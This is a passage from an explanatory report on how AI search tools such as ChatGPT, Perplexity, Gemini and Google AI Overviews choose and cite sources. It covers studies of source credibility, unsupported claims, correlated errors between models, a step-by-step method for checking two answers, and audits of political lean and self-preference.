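GPT-5 scored 89.1 out of 100, and the other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, a range of only about a quarter of a point on the original scale. To check the language model's scores, two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand. The model's average error was between 0.37 and 0.91 points, depending on the quality. The researchers had used the same pages to tune the model, so its errors on new pages may be larger. Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of pages, but if the model tends to overrate a certain kind of website, systems that cite it often will score too high.

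GPT-5's lead came from accuracy, objectivity and signs of authority. It ranked only sixth on relevance, just behind ordinary Google results. Good sources didn't guarantee correct answers. GPT-4o had the fourth-highest score for source quality but answered only 5% of the benchmark's reasoning questions correctly, the lowest share, compared with 18% for GPT-5. The benchmark had only 20 of these questions, so the percentages are rough.

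The score depends on the search tool as well as the model. When Jin and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model without reasoning two different search tools, its sources scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. For a DeepSeek model with reasoning, Tavily did slightly better. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company behind Gensee, which ranked third among the 12 systems, so an independent test would be useful.

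**Credibility.** Vykopal and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking for OpenAI and Perplexity. In the second half of 2025, they asked four chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They rated each cited website using Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that assesses news outlets, and added their own categories for sites such as government pages. Perplexity had the highest share of credible sources and GPT-5 the lowest, with the Chinese assistant Qwen Chat (80%) and GPT-4o in between.

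The two studies can disagree because they measured different things. Jin's team scored individual pages on everyday questions, while Vykopal's team rated whole websites and asked only about false claims. Fact-checking sites supplied 35% of Perplexity's citations and 24% of GPT-5's, which helped Perplexity in this test of false claims but might not on a question about laptops. GPT-5's mode also seems to affect how credible its sources are. It switched to its slower thinking mode in 58 of 600 conversations, where 86% of its rated sources were credible, the same share as Perplexity's. Because GPT-5 switched modes automatically, the questions in those conversations may have had better sources available.

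Only 2.0% of GPT-5's rated sources and 0.7% of Perplexity's had low credibility. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about six, so a reader was more likely to see a low-credibility source with GPT-5. Disinformation sites appeared in 15% of GPT-5's conversations and 3.5% of Perplexity's.

The AI systems that Chen and colleagues tested cited newer pages than Google returned. The median age of Google's pages was 130 days for electronics and 493 days for cars. For cars, the median was 148 days for Claude, 162 for GPT-4o and 217 for Perplexity. These figures leave out the many pages the researchers couldn't date. They found dates for 93% of Claude's pages about electronics but only 43% of Perplexity's pages about cars.

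A newer page is better for a price or a software version, but not necessarily for a historical fact. In Jin and colleagues' data, freshness barely correlated with any other quality, so a recent date is a poor guide to a page's accuracy.

*Synthetic Sources?* used Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, on the 19,154 cited pages whose text the researchers could extract. It classified about 16% as AI-generated. In tests, Pangram incorrectly flagged none of 200 texts written by people, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the real share would be about 23%.

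Copilot's 28% share of AI-generated pages is far above the other systems' figures, but the gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity may not be real. ChatGPT's 7.3% matches the result of dividing its AI-generated pages by all its sources, including those the researchers couldn't read. If about 73% of its sources were readable, as in the whole collection, AI-generated pages would make up 10% of the readable ones, slightly above Perplexity's 9.4%.

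AI-generated text can be accurate. Some of the pages Pangram flagged were in PubMed Central, the American government's archive of medical papers, where a researcher might have used AI to improve the English. The study didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate.

### Whether the cited pages support the text

An answer can cite a high-quality page for a claim the page doesn't contain. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They split the text into individual factual claims and used a language model to compare each claim with all the pages the overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support in those pages.

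| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

The overviews averaged about one and a half unsupported claims each. The language model's verdicts were reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked, but it lacked some of the sources Google had used because the researchers didn't collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Live information caused further errors. Many weather forecasts appeared to lack support because the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

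A claim that the cited sources don't support may still be true, since it could have come from the model's training data. But the reader can't confirm it from the links, and an overview looks the same whether or not its claims have support.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims. Results from Vykopal and colleagues show the same pattern across providers. GPT-5 had the lowest share of credible sources, but its cited pages supported 85% of its factual claims, close to Perplexity's 86%. Qwen Chat had a higher share of credible sources than GPT-5, but its cited pages supported only 74% of its claims. Readers who choose a provider with reputable sources therefore still need to check what the pages contain.

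A reader might also encounter a rate higher than 11.0%, because Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any cited page supported it. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, the link directly after a claim supported it less than half the time. A reader who clicks only the nearest link may wrongly conclude that the claim has no source.

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Google returned the original article in its first three results for every excerpt. The AI tools often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer, and some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites.

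*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) is a newer and larger test that the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to DW, one of the German broadcasters that took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major factual errors.

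The EBU reports that the share of the assistants' answers about BBC content with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first test to 37% in the later one. In the later test, the share was about a third for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and about half for Gemini. The broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work, and their journalists judged the answers, which might have made the judging strict.

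These percentages look much worse than the 11.0% for AI Overviews, partly because they are percentages of answers, while the 11.0% is a percentage of claims. Counted by answer, 58% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had at least one unsupported claim.

### What agreement between two systems is worth

A reader who can't check every page might ask a second system and trust the answer if the two agree. This helps less if the systems tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

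Suppose ChatGPT and Gemini each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64/68).

If the systems tend to fail together, they agree more often but their agreement means less. With p as the accuracy of each system and ρ as the correlation between their errors, the probability that an agreed answer is right is:

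P(right | agree) = (p² + ρp(1 − p)) / (p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p))

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 (errors coincide) | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the second system always gives the same answer as the first, so it adds no information. When two systems almost always agree, their agreement may therefore make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

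A reader can also use disagreement between the two systems to spot questions that need checking. When the systems give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and if they are equally accurate, the chance that ChatGPT is right falls from 80% to 50%.

All of this assumes that the systems are usually right. On a question that involves a common misconception, each might be right only 40% of the time. Even if their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would then be right only 31% of the time (0.16/0.52), so agreement would make the wrong answer more likely.

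Language models from different companies often fail on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. In the example above, with a correlation of 0.77, an answer the systems agreed on would be right 82% of the time, hardly better than one system alone.

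That figure is only an illustration, because forecast errors differ from wrong yes-or-no answers. A surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately.

On questions with more than two possible answers, agreement should be stronger evidence, since two systems that are both wrong could give different wrong answers. If there were five equally likely wrong answers and the errors were independent, an answer both systems gave would be right nearly 99% of the time. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

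Asking one system the same question again is an even weaker test of accuracy, because it can reveal that an answer is unstable but not that it is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 50 repeated answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. It would be wrong less often on easier questions.

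None of these studies measured how errors correlate between AI search products. When systems read different pages, their mistakes might be more independent than those of models that answer without searching, provided the pages are independent of each other.

### Why different links can lead to the same evidence

Two systems can cite different web pages and still rely on the same piece of evidence. In the simplest case, the pages contain the same text, such as a news agency report that several websites have published. Some of the tools in the Tow Center's test cited such copies.

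Pages with different wording can also rely on the same source. A magazine, a shop and a health blog might each describe a study in their own words without checking its results. If the study is wrong, all three pages and the answers based on them are wrong too.

If two systems faithfully repeat their sources, the correlation between their errors in the earlier table can be read as the share of questions for which they depend on the same original, regardless of how many different links they cite. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time. If the systems always depend on the same original, an agreed answer is right 80% of the time. If they depend on the same original for half of the questions and on independent ones for the rest, the correlation is 0.5, and an agreed answer is right 86% of the time.

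Models from different providers tend to favor the same websites, so separate searches can end with the same few publishers. Some claims also come from training data instead of the cited pages, and providers probably train their models on much of the same text. AI-generated pages could make this worse, since one model's mistake can appear on a page that another provider's system later cites. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

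The wording of a reader's question can push both systems toward the same mistake. Vykopal and colleagues worded some prompts as if the user already believed the false claim. With these prompts, the share of low-credibility sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% for GPT-4o and from 1.9% to 2.2% for GPT-5, but stayed about the same for Perplexity. The increases are small enough to be chance, but wording the question neutrally avoids the risk and has no drawback.

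### How to check two answers

Suppose someone with a gas boiler asks ChatGPT and Gemini whether a heat pump would lower their heating bills, and both answer that heat pumps cut bills by 40%. ChatGPT cites a newspaper and an installer's blog, and Gemini cites a home magazine and a consumer group.

1. **Choose the claim that matters.** The reader's decision depends on the 40%, so that is the claim to check. A long answer may contain a dozen others that can safely be ignored.

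2. **Trace the claim to its origin.** Open the cited pages and follow their references back to whoever collected the evidence. The newspaper, the blog and the magazine all took the 40% from a press release by a heat pump trade association. The consumer group used a government field trial. If a page gives no source for a figure, search for the exact figure and a few words around it, and treat the claim as unconfirmed if no origin turns up.

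3. **Count origins instead of links.** The two answers have four links but only two origins, the association's survey and the government trial. If the trial had reused the association's data, there would be only one. An origin with something to sell also deserves less weight, and here the association represents companies that make heat pumps.

4. **Check that the page supports the claim.** Find the passage and read the text around it, including the date and the conditions. The association's survey covered only homes that had replaced oil heating. The government trial included homes with gas boilers, and their bills fell by 5%. The consumer group's page reports this correctly, but Gemini attached the link to the wrong figure. Both systems agreed on 40%, yet no source supports that figure for this household.

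5. **If the answers disagree, ask each system again in a new session.** A disagreement that disappears was probably run-to-run variation. If it persists, compare the origins, starting with their dates, because one system may be using an older price or rule. When both origins are current and credible, the evidence itself may be in dispute, and a third AI answer won't settle it.

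## Judging whether source selection is neutral

An AI search system can be neutral in one sense but not in another. Three tests cover most complaints of bias. A system treats sources equally if it is equally likely to cite pages with equally good content, whoever published them. It is balanced if its citations represent the main viewpoints on a question in fair proportion. It is independent if the provider's own interests, such as owning a website, don't affect what it cites.

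Suppose someone asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its center. The search returns 12 equally good pages, nine against the charge and three in favor. Three of the nine pages against the charge are videos on a site the provider owns. The system has room for six citations and could choose them in several ways.

| How the system chooses six pages | Equal treatment | Balance | Independence |
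|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 12 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| All three in favor, plus three random pages against | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| All three in favor, plus the provider's own three videos | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Random choice gives every page a 50% chance of being selected, but the average list then has 4.5 pages against the charge and 1.5 in favor. The second method balances the list by giving each page in favor a 100% chance and each page against it a 33% chance. No method can pass both tests with these 12 pages, because giving every page an equal chance reproduces the imbalance in the search results.

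The second method could also pick the provider's three videos by chance and produce the same list as the third. A reader can therefore judge balance from one list, but needs many lists or an experiment to judge equal treatment and independence.

Judging balance also requires deciding what proportion of sources is fair. Equal numbers of sources for each side may suit a dispute over road charges, but on whether vaccines cause autism, they would make a rejected claim look as if half of experts supported it.

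### Kinds of website

The best evidence on whether models treat publishers equally comes from experiments that change only the publisher's name. Khan and colleagues found that such changes affect which articles models pick. Audits of real products show which kinds of website each system cites, but they can't hold the content equal.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics into three groups: companies' own sites ("brand"), independent media and reviewers ("earned"), and forums and other sites where users write the content ("social"). They checked a sample by hand.

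| System | Earned | Brand | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 41% | 26% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 46% | 8% |

The paper's text omits the brand shares for Claude and GPT-4o and the social shares for Perplexity and Gemini, so the table gives what remains after subtracting the reported shares. Claude's row also needs some caution because, for two of the three question types, Claude returned no links for most questions until the researchers explicitly told it to search.

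All four AI systems cited social sites much less than Google Search did. That would be unequal treatment only if the forum posts were as good as the pages the systems cited instead, and the study didn't score the content. An engineer's explanation is probably better than a forum thread for "How do OLED TVs work?", but owners' posts may be the best evidence available on whether a pair of headphones breaks after a year.

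The mix of sources also depended on what the user wanted. Independent media made up 59% to 86% of the AI systems' sources when the question compared products, while companies' own sites made up 52% to 68% when the user wanted to buy something. Depending on which questions it tested, a manufacturer could therefore conclude that AI search ignores its website or favors it.

Naming a different country made little difference to the type of source. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, an earlier study by the same four researchers, independent media made up 74.2% of the sources AI search cited about software for Canada and 72.7% for the United States. Almost none were social sites in either country.

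In the mental health audit by Nguyen and colleagues, each product cited a different type of source most often. The table shows the main types for the English questions.

| Type of source | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 26.4% | 20.9% | 14.2% |
| Academic | 22.3% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Commercial health | 22.7% | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| Nonprofit hospitals | 9.1% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
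| Charities and advocacy groups | 10.0% | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| Wikipedia and similar | 6.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Social media and video | 1.5% | 1.0% | 8.2% |

For both ChatGPT and Perplexity, the most-cited type of source led the second by less than four percentage points, so calling one "the government product" and the other "the academic product" would exaggerate the difference. The subject of the question mattered more. Academic sources made up 56.9% of citations on whether a treatment works, while commercial health sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx had their largest share (33.7%) on medication, where companies have the most to sell.

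Some of these differences may come from how a provider builds its product. When used through the API, Google's gemini-3.5-flash cited commercial health sites in 12.5% of its citations, about half the share in AI Overviews. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini cited no such sites. But the products may run on different models, which could also explain the differences.

An odd source can be the result of an error rather than a preference. One answer about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic, apparently because the names look alike.

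### The political leaning of cited news

Yang rated the political leaning and quality of the news sites cited in Search Arena conversations from March to May 2025. The political score is based on who shares a site's articles on Twitter, according to a panel of over 1.5 million users matched to American voter records. It runs from −1 for sites shared mostly by Democrats to +1 for sites shared mostly by Republicans. Yang classified sites below −0.33 as left-leaning and sites above 0.33 as right-leaning. The quality score combines ratings from several organizations.

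| Provider's models | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

(Yang's text gives the center shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the rows add up to about 100% only if they are swapped as here.)

All three providers' models cited far more left-leaning than right-leaning news, and the pattern remained after Yang accounted for the topic and purpose of the question and the user's country. Which provider leans most depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Google has the largest difference between left and right, at 25.5 percentage points, and OpenAI the smallest, at 14.2. But OpenAI has the highest ratio, with about 48 left-leaning sources cited for every right-leaning one, compared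 with 33 for Google and 20 for Perplexity.

The score also works poorly outside the United States. It classifies Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC as left-leaning based on which Americans share them. Those three sites accounted for 3.9 of OpenAI's 14.5 percentage points.

Even for American outlets, a political lean in the citations might not come from a political preference. If right-leaning outlets have lower quality ratings on average, a system that chose sources purely by quality would treat all outlets equally but still cite few right-leaning ones, so its citations would be unbalanced.

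Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one of them. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the news had a statistically significant association with the user's choice, though users tended to prefer longer answers. Users may not have looked at the sources closely, or any effect of the sources may have been too small to detect.

A larger study, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), found a similar lean in more systems. It compared six AI search systems with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, most of them taken from American search and social media trends in July and August 2025. On Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the average rating of the sources was left of zero for all eight systems, so the lean is not unique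 to AI search.

The same study singles out Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Of the rated sites that Gemini cited, 6.4% scored below −5, which the researchers call far left. Grok was the least neutral by another measure, because the sources in only 16% of its rated responses averaged exactly zero. This measure is strange because a response that cites a far-left site and an equally far-right site counts as neutral, but one with a single source slightly off center does not. Grok also cited nothing in 82% of its responses, so the 16% figure covers only a small part of what users saw.

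OpenAI's models also tended to cite left-leaning sites with high credibility ratings when checking political claims, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). They most often cited PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that scores about −0.3 on the scale Yang used. The score is based on PolitiFact's audience and doesn't measure whether its verdicts favor one party.

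AI search doesn't lean left everywhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that an Icelandic information service wrote after searching the web. The researchers could match 153 citations to nine Icelandic news outlets, and 57% of these went to outlets whose audiences lean right, according to a national survey. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The sample is small, but it is enough to provide a counterexample.

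A balanced list of sources doesn't guarantee a balanced answer, so an audit of the links alone can miss whether an answer takes a side. When Grossman and colleagues asked debate questions in December 2025, such as whether governments should restrict meat to slow global warming, 33.4% of Google's AI Overviews opened with an answer for or against, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

### The provider's own websites

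Google owns YouTube, and three studies found that its AI Overviews cite YouTube heavily. Grossman and colleagues found that youtube.com and google.com each appeared in AI Overviews for a larger share of queries than in Google Search results. YouTube also appeared more often in Gemini than in Google Search, but by a smaller margin. In the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran in March and April 2026, YouTube was the most-cited site in AI Overviews, with 5.49% of citations. In the mental health audit, YouTube received 7.7% of AI Overviews' citations, while all social media and video sites together received at most 1.5% in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

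Self-preference could explain these results, but so could other factors. YouTube is by far the largest video site, and Google may be able to read its videos' transcripts more easily than other companies can. Facebook and Instagram ranked third and fourth in Xu's data, with 3.68% and 3.65%. Both belong to Meta, a Google competitor, so AI Overviews may favor large social platforms in general.

The owner of a site is also not always the author of its pages. If an overview cites a hospital's video on YouTube, the medical advice comes from the hospital, but Google, which owns YouTube, can earn advertising revenue when someone watches the video.

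Baidu relies on its own sites much more visibly. Li and colleagues counted the websites in Baidu's and Google's overviews in June and July 2026, treating each subdomain as a separate site. The Gini index in the table measures concentration and is 0 if a system cites every site equally often and approaches 1 if a few sites receive nearly all the citations.

| System and language | Sites cited | Share of the most-cited site | Gini index |
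|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Chinese | 443 | 27.1% | 0.895 |
| Google, Chinese | 2,843 | 6.6% | 0.500 |
| Google, English | 2,677 | 5.5% | 0.462 |

Baidu's most-cited sites were mainly its own, including its encyclopedia Baike, its publishing platform Baijiahao and its question-and-answer site Zhidao. Counting them as one source would make the concentration even higher. The average overview displayed 15 different sites, but a list that long can still depend heavily on one company.

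This is stronger evidence than the YouTube figures, but it doesn't prove that Baidu favors its sites because it owns them. Google's Chinese overviews also cited Baike, which suggests Baike's pages are useful even to a company that earns nothing from them. The researchers collected the data from Milan with questions translated from English, so someone in Beijing asking their own question might see different sources.

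In this audit, Baidu's and Google's Chinese overviews had a Jaccard overlap of 0.032, almost the same as the 0.034 between Google's Chinese and English overviews. Baidu's much shorter list limits the first score, so the similar scores don't show that language and company matter equally. By containment, the share of one list's sites that also appear in the other, language separated the sources more than company did. Google's Chinese overviews included 103 of Baidu's 443 sites (23%), but only 179 of the 2,677 sites in Google's English overviews (7%).

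European law has a test for one kind of self-preference. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services above similar ones from other companies. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced that €460 million of the total was for favoring Google's own services, such as shopping, hotel and sports results, in Google Search. The full decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), applies this rule.

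According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, to apply the rule the Commission had to show that Google offers a service distinct from the search engine, that other companies offer similar services in the results, and that Google gives its own service more prominence. It didn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm.

Google argued in part that direct answers are what a modern search engine produces, so they are not a separate service. It also argued that its features help users. The Washington Examiner's *EU fines Google $1 billion over antitrust violations* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the decision "product degradation" and said it would force Google to remove live hotel and flight prices. A company can show its own service first because it profits from doing so, because the service is better, or, often, for both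 reasons.

The decision covers nine services, but not YouTube or AI Overviews. Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and was still discussing these proposals with the Commission in July. The first part of the test could be the hardest to apply to these features, because Google can argue that an AI summary is part of the search engine.

### Questions in other languages

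Nguyen and colleagues also measured where citations led when people asked three mental health questions in other languages. They counted citations to national domains, such as .jp for Japanese, and then added citations to pages in the user's language on other domains.

| Language | National domains | With other pages in the language |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1% | 42.6% |
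| Hindi | 11.8% | 35.9% |
| Spanish | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| Nepali | 3.9% | 24.9% |
| Twi (spoken in Ghana) | 2.5% | 37.6% |

Spanish questions most often led to Spanish pages on American government sites, such as MedlinePlus. Those pages may be accurate, but one of the three questions asked for help with suicidal thoughts, and an American crisis line is little help to someone in Colombia. The annotators were in the United States, which may partly explain why American sites were cited most often.

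The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to which pages are available in each language. Japan has many health institutions with their own websites, while much of the official material in Ukrainian was written by foreign governments for refugees. A system could treat every available page equally and still send most Spanish speakers to American sites, because the United States has published so many pages in Spanish.

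The products differed on the same questions, so the supply of sources doesn't explain everything. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 citations in each of the seven languages. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 in English but 4.3 in Twi, and gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones. Google AI Overviews gave no sources in 30% of its Hindi answers.

### Whether divergence is a fault

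When providers cite different sources, no single company decides what everyone reads. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that generative search has already broken Google's dominance. A publisher missing from one system can still reach readers through another, as the BBC does through Perplexity. Mistakes also spread less widely. In the mental health audit, ten domains received 43.6% of all English citations, so an error on one of them could reach a large share of users, and even more if all three products relied on the same ten.

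The counterargument is that the public as a whole can see a wider variety of sources without any one person doing so. If half of a country uses a system that cites 20 news outlets and the other half uses a system that cites 20 different ones, the country sees 40 outlets, but each person sees only 20 and shares none of them with the other half. Few people choose a product for its sources or know that another would cite different ones. Yang's finding that people didn't favor answers with more balanced or higher-quality news suggests that competition won't correct this.

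The benefit may also be smaller than the low overlap suggests. OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's models cited different news outlets but leaned in the same direction, so someone who switched between them would see new outlets more often than new viewpoints. Overall, the variety seems worth keeping, and the stronger complaint is that users can't see it. A provider could reduce that problem by showing which other pages its system found, and it wouldn't have to cite the same sources as its competitors.

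### What overlap shows about bias

Low overlap between two systems' citations doesn't show which system is biased, because the score is the same whichever one is compared with the other. It doesn't show that either is biased, since two systems could each cite five pages for a proposal and five against it, yet have an overlap of zero because they chose entirely different pages. Two systems that cite the same ten pages, all in favor of the proposal, would have an overlap of 1 despite both being one-sided.

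Systems can agree because they share a fault. Zhang and colleagues found that search engines often returned the same malicious websites for the same question. For 85% of the pairs of engines, the average Jaccard overlap between these sites was above 0.5. Most of the affected responses had only about one such site, so a single match was enough for a high score, but this agreement didn't protect users. All eight systems in the study also shared a political lean, so their agreement on that doesn't show that they select sources neutrally.

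### What an auditor needs before calling a provider biased

An auditor first has to state a standard for neutrality, ideally before collecting any data, since the choice of standard can decide the result. Grossman and colleagues found slightly more sources of questionable credibility in Google's AI Overviews than in Google Search on questions about politicians. Xu and colleagues found the opposite on trending political searches, with an average credibility score of 0.74 for AI Overviews and 0.64 for the first page of results. The two studies used different credibility ratings and different questions. For the suspicion that AI Overviews favor YouTube because Google owns it, a suitable standard would be that a YouTube video is as likely to be cited as an equally good video elsewhere.

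The auditor also needs a comparison group. Google Search is a poor one on its own, because Google runs it and might favor YouTube there too. Grossman's comparison shows that AI Overviews cite YouTube more than Google Search returns it, but it doesn't show how often a neutral system would cite YouTube. Adding systems from companies with no stake in YouTube helps, as long as those systems can read YouTube pages as easily as Google can.

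Repeated runs show whether the difference between systems is larger than the variation within each one, but they can't make up for a narrow set of questions. YouTube's 7.7% in the mental health audit comes from 200 answers to only 20 questions, and videos may be much more common for those subjects than for tax law.

Finally, the auditor needs to know which pages the system could have cited. The BBC blocks Google's AI crawler, so Gemini's failure to cite the BBC is not evidence of hostility. Publishers can also use settings that keep their pages out of AI Overviews, so Xu and colleagues limit their findings to pages that Google was allowed to use.

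Suppose YouTube receives 8% of the citations in AI Overviews. If it also supplies 8% of the candidate pages, the model isn't favoring it, and any preference must come from the search that found those pages. If it supplies only 2%, the system cites YouTube at four times its share of the candidates, but the videos might answer the questions better. To rule that out, the auditor could give the model identical transcripts labelled as coming from YouTube or from a rival video site, as Khan and colleagues did with the names of news outlets. If Google's model chose the YouTube label more often and other companies' models did not, self-preference would be the most likely explanation.
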